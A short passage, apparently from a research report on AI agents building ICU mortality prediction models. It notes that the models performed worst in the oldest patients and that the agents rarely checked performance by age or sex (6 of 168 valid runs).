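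Average scores also didn't show how performance varied with patients' age. In all four tasks on predicting death in intensive care, every valid model had its lowest AUC in the oldest third of patients. The average AUC gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.065 to 0.084. The simple models had similar gaps, so deaths may be harder to predict in older patients. The agents compared performance by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid runs, so a hospital with many elderly patients would need to ask for that comparison.
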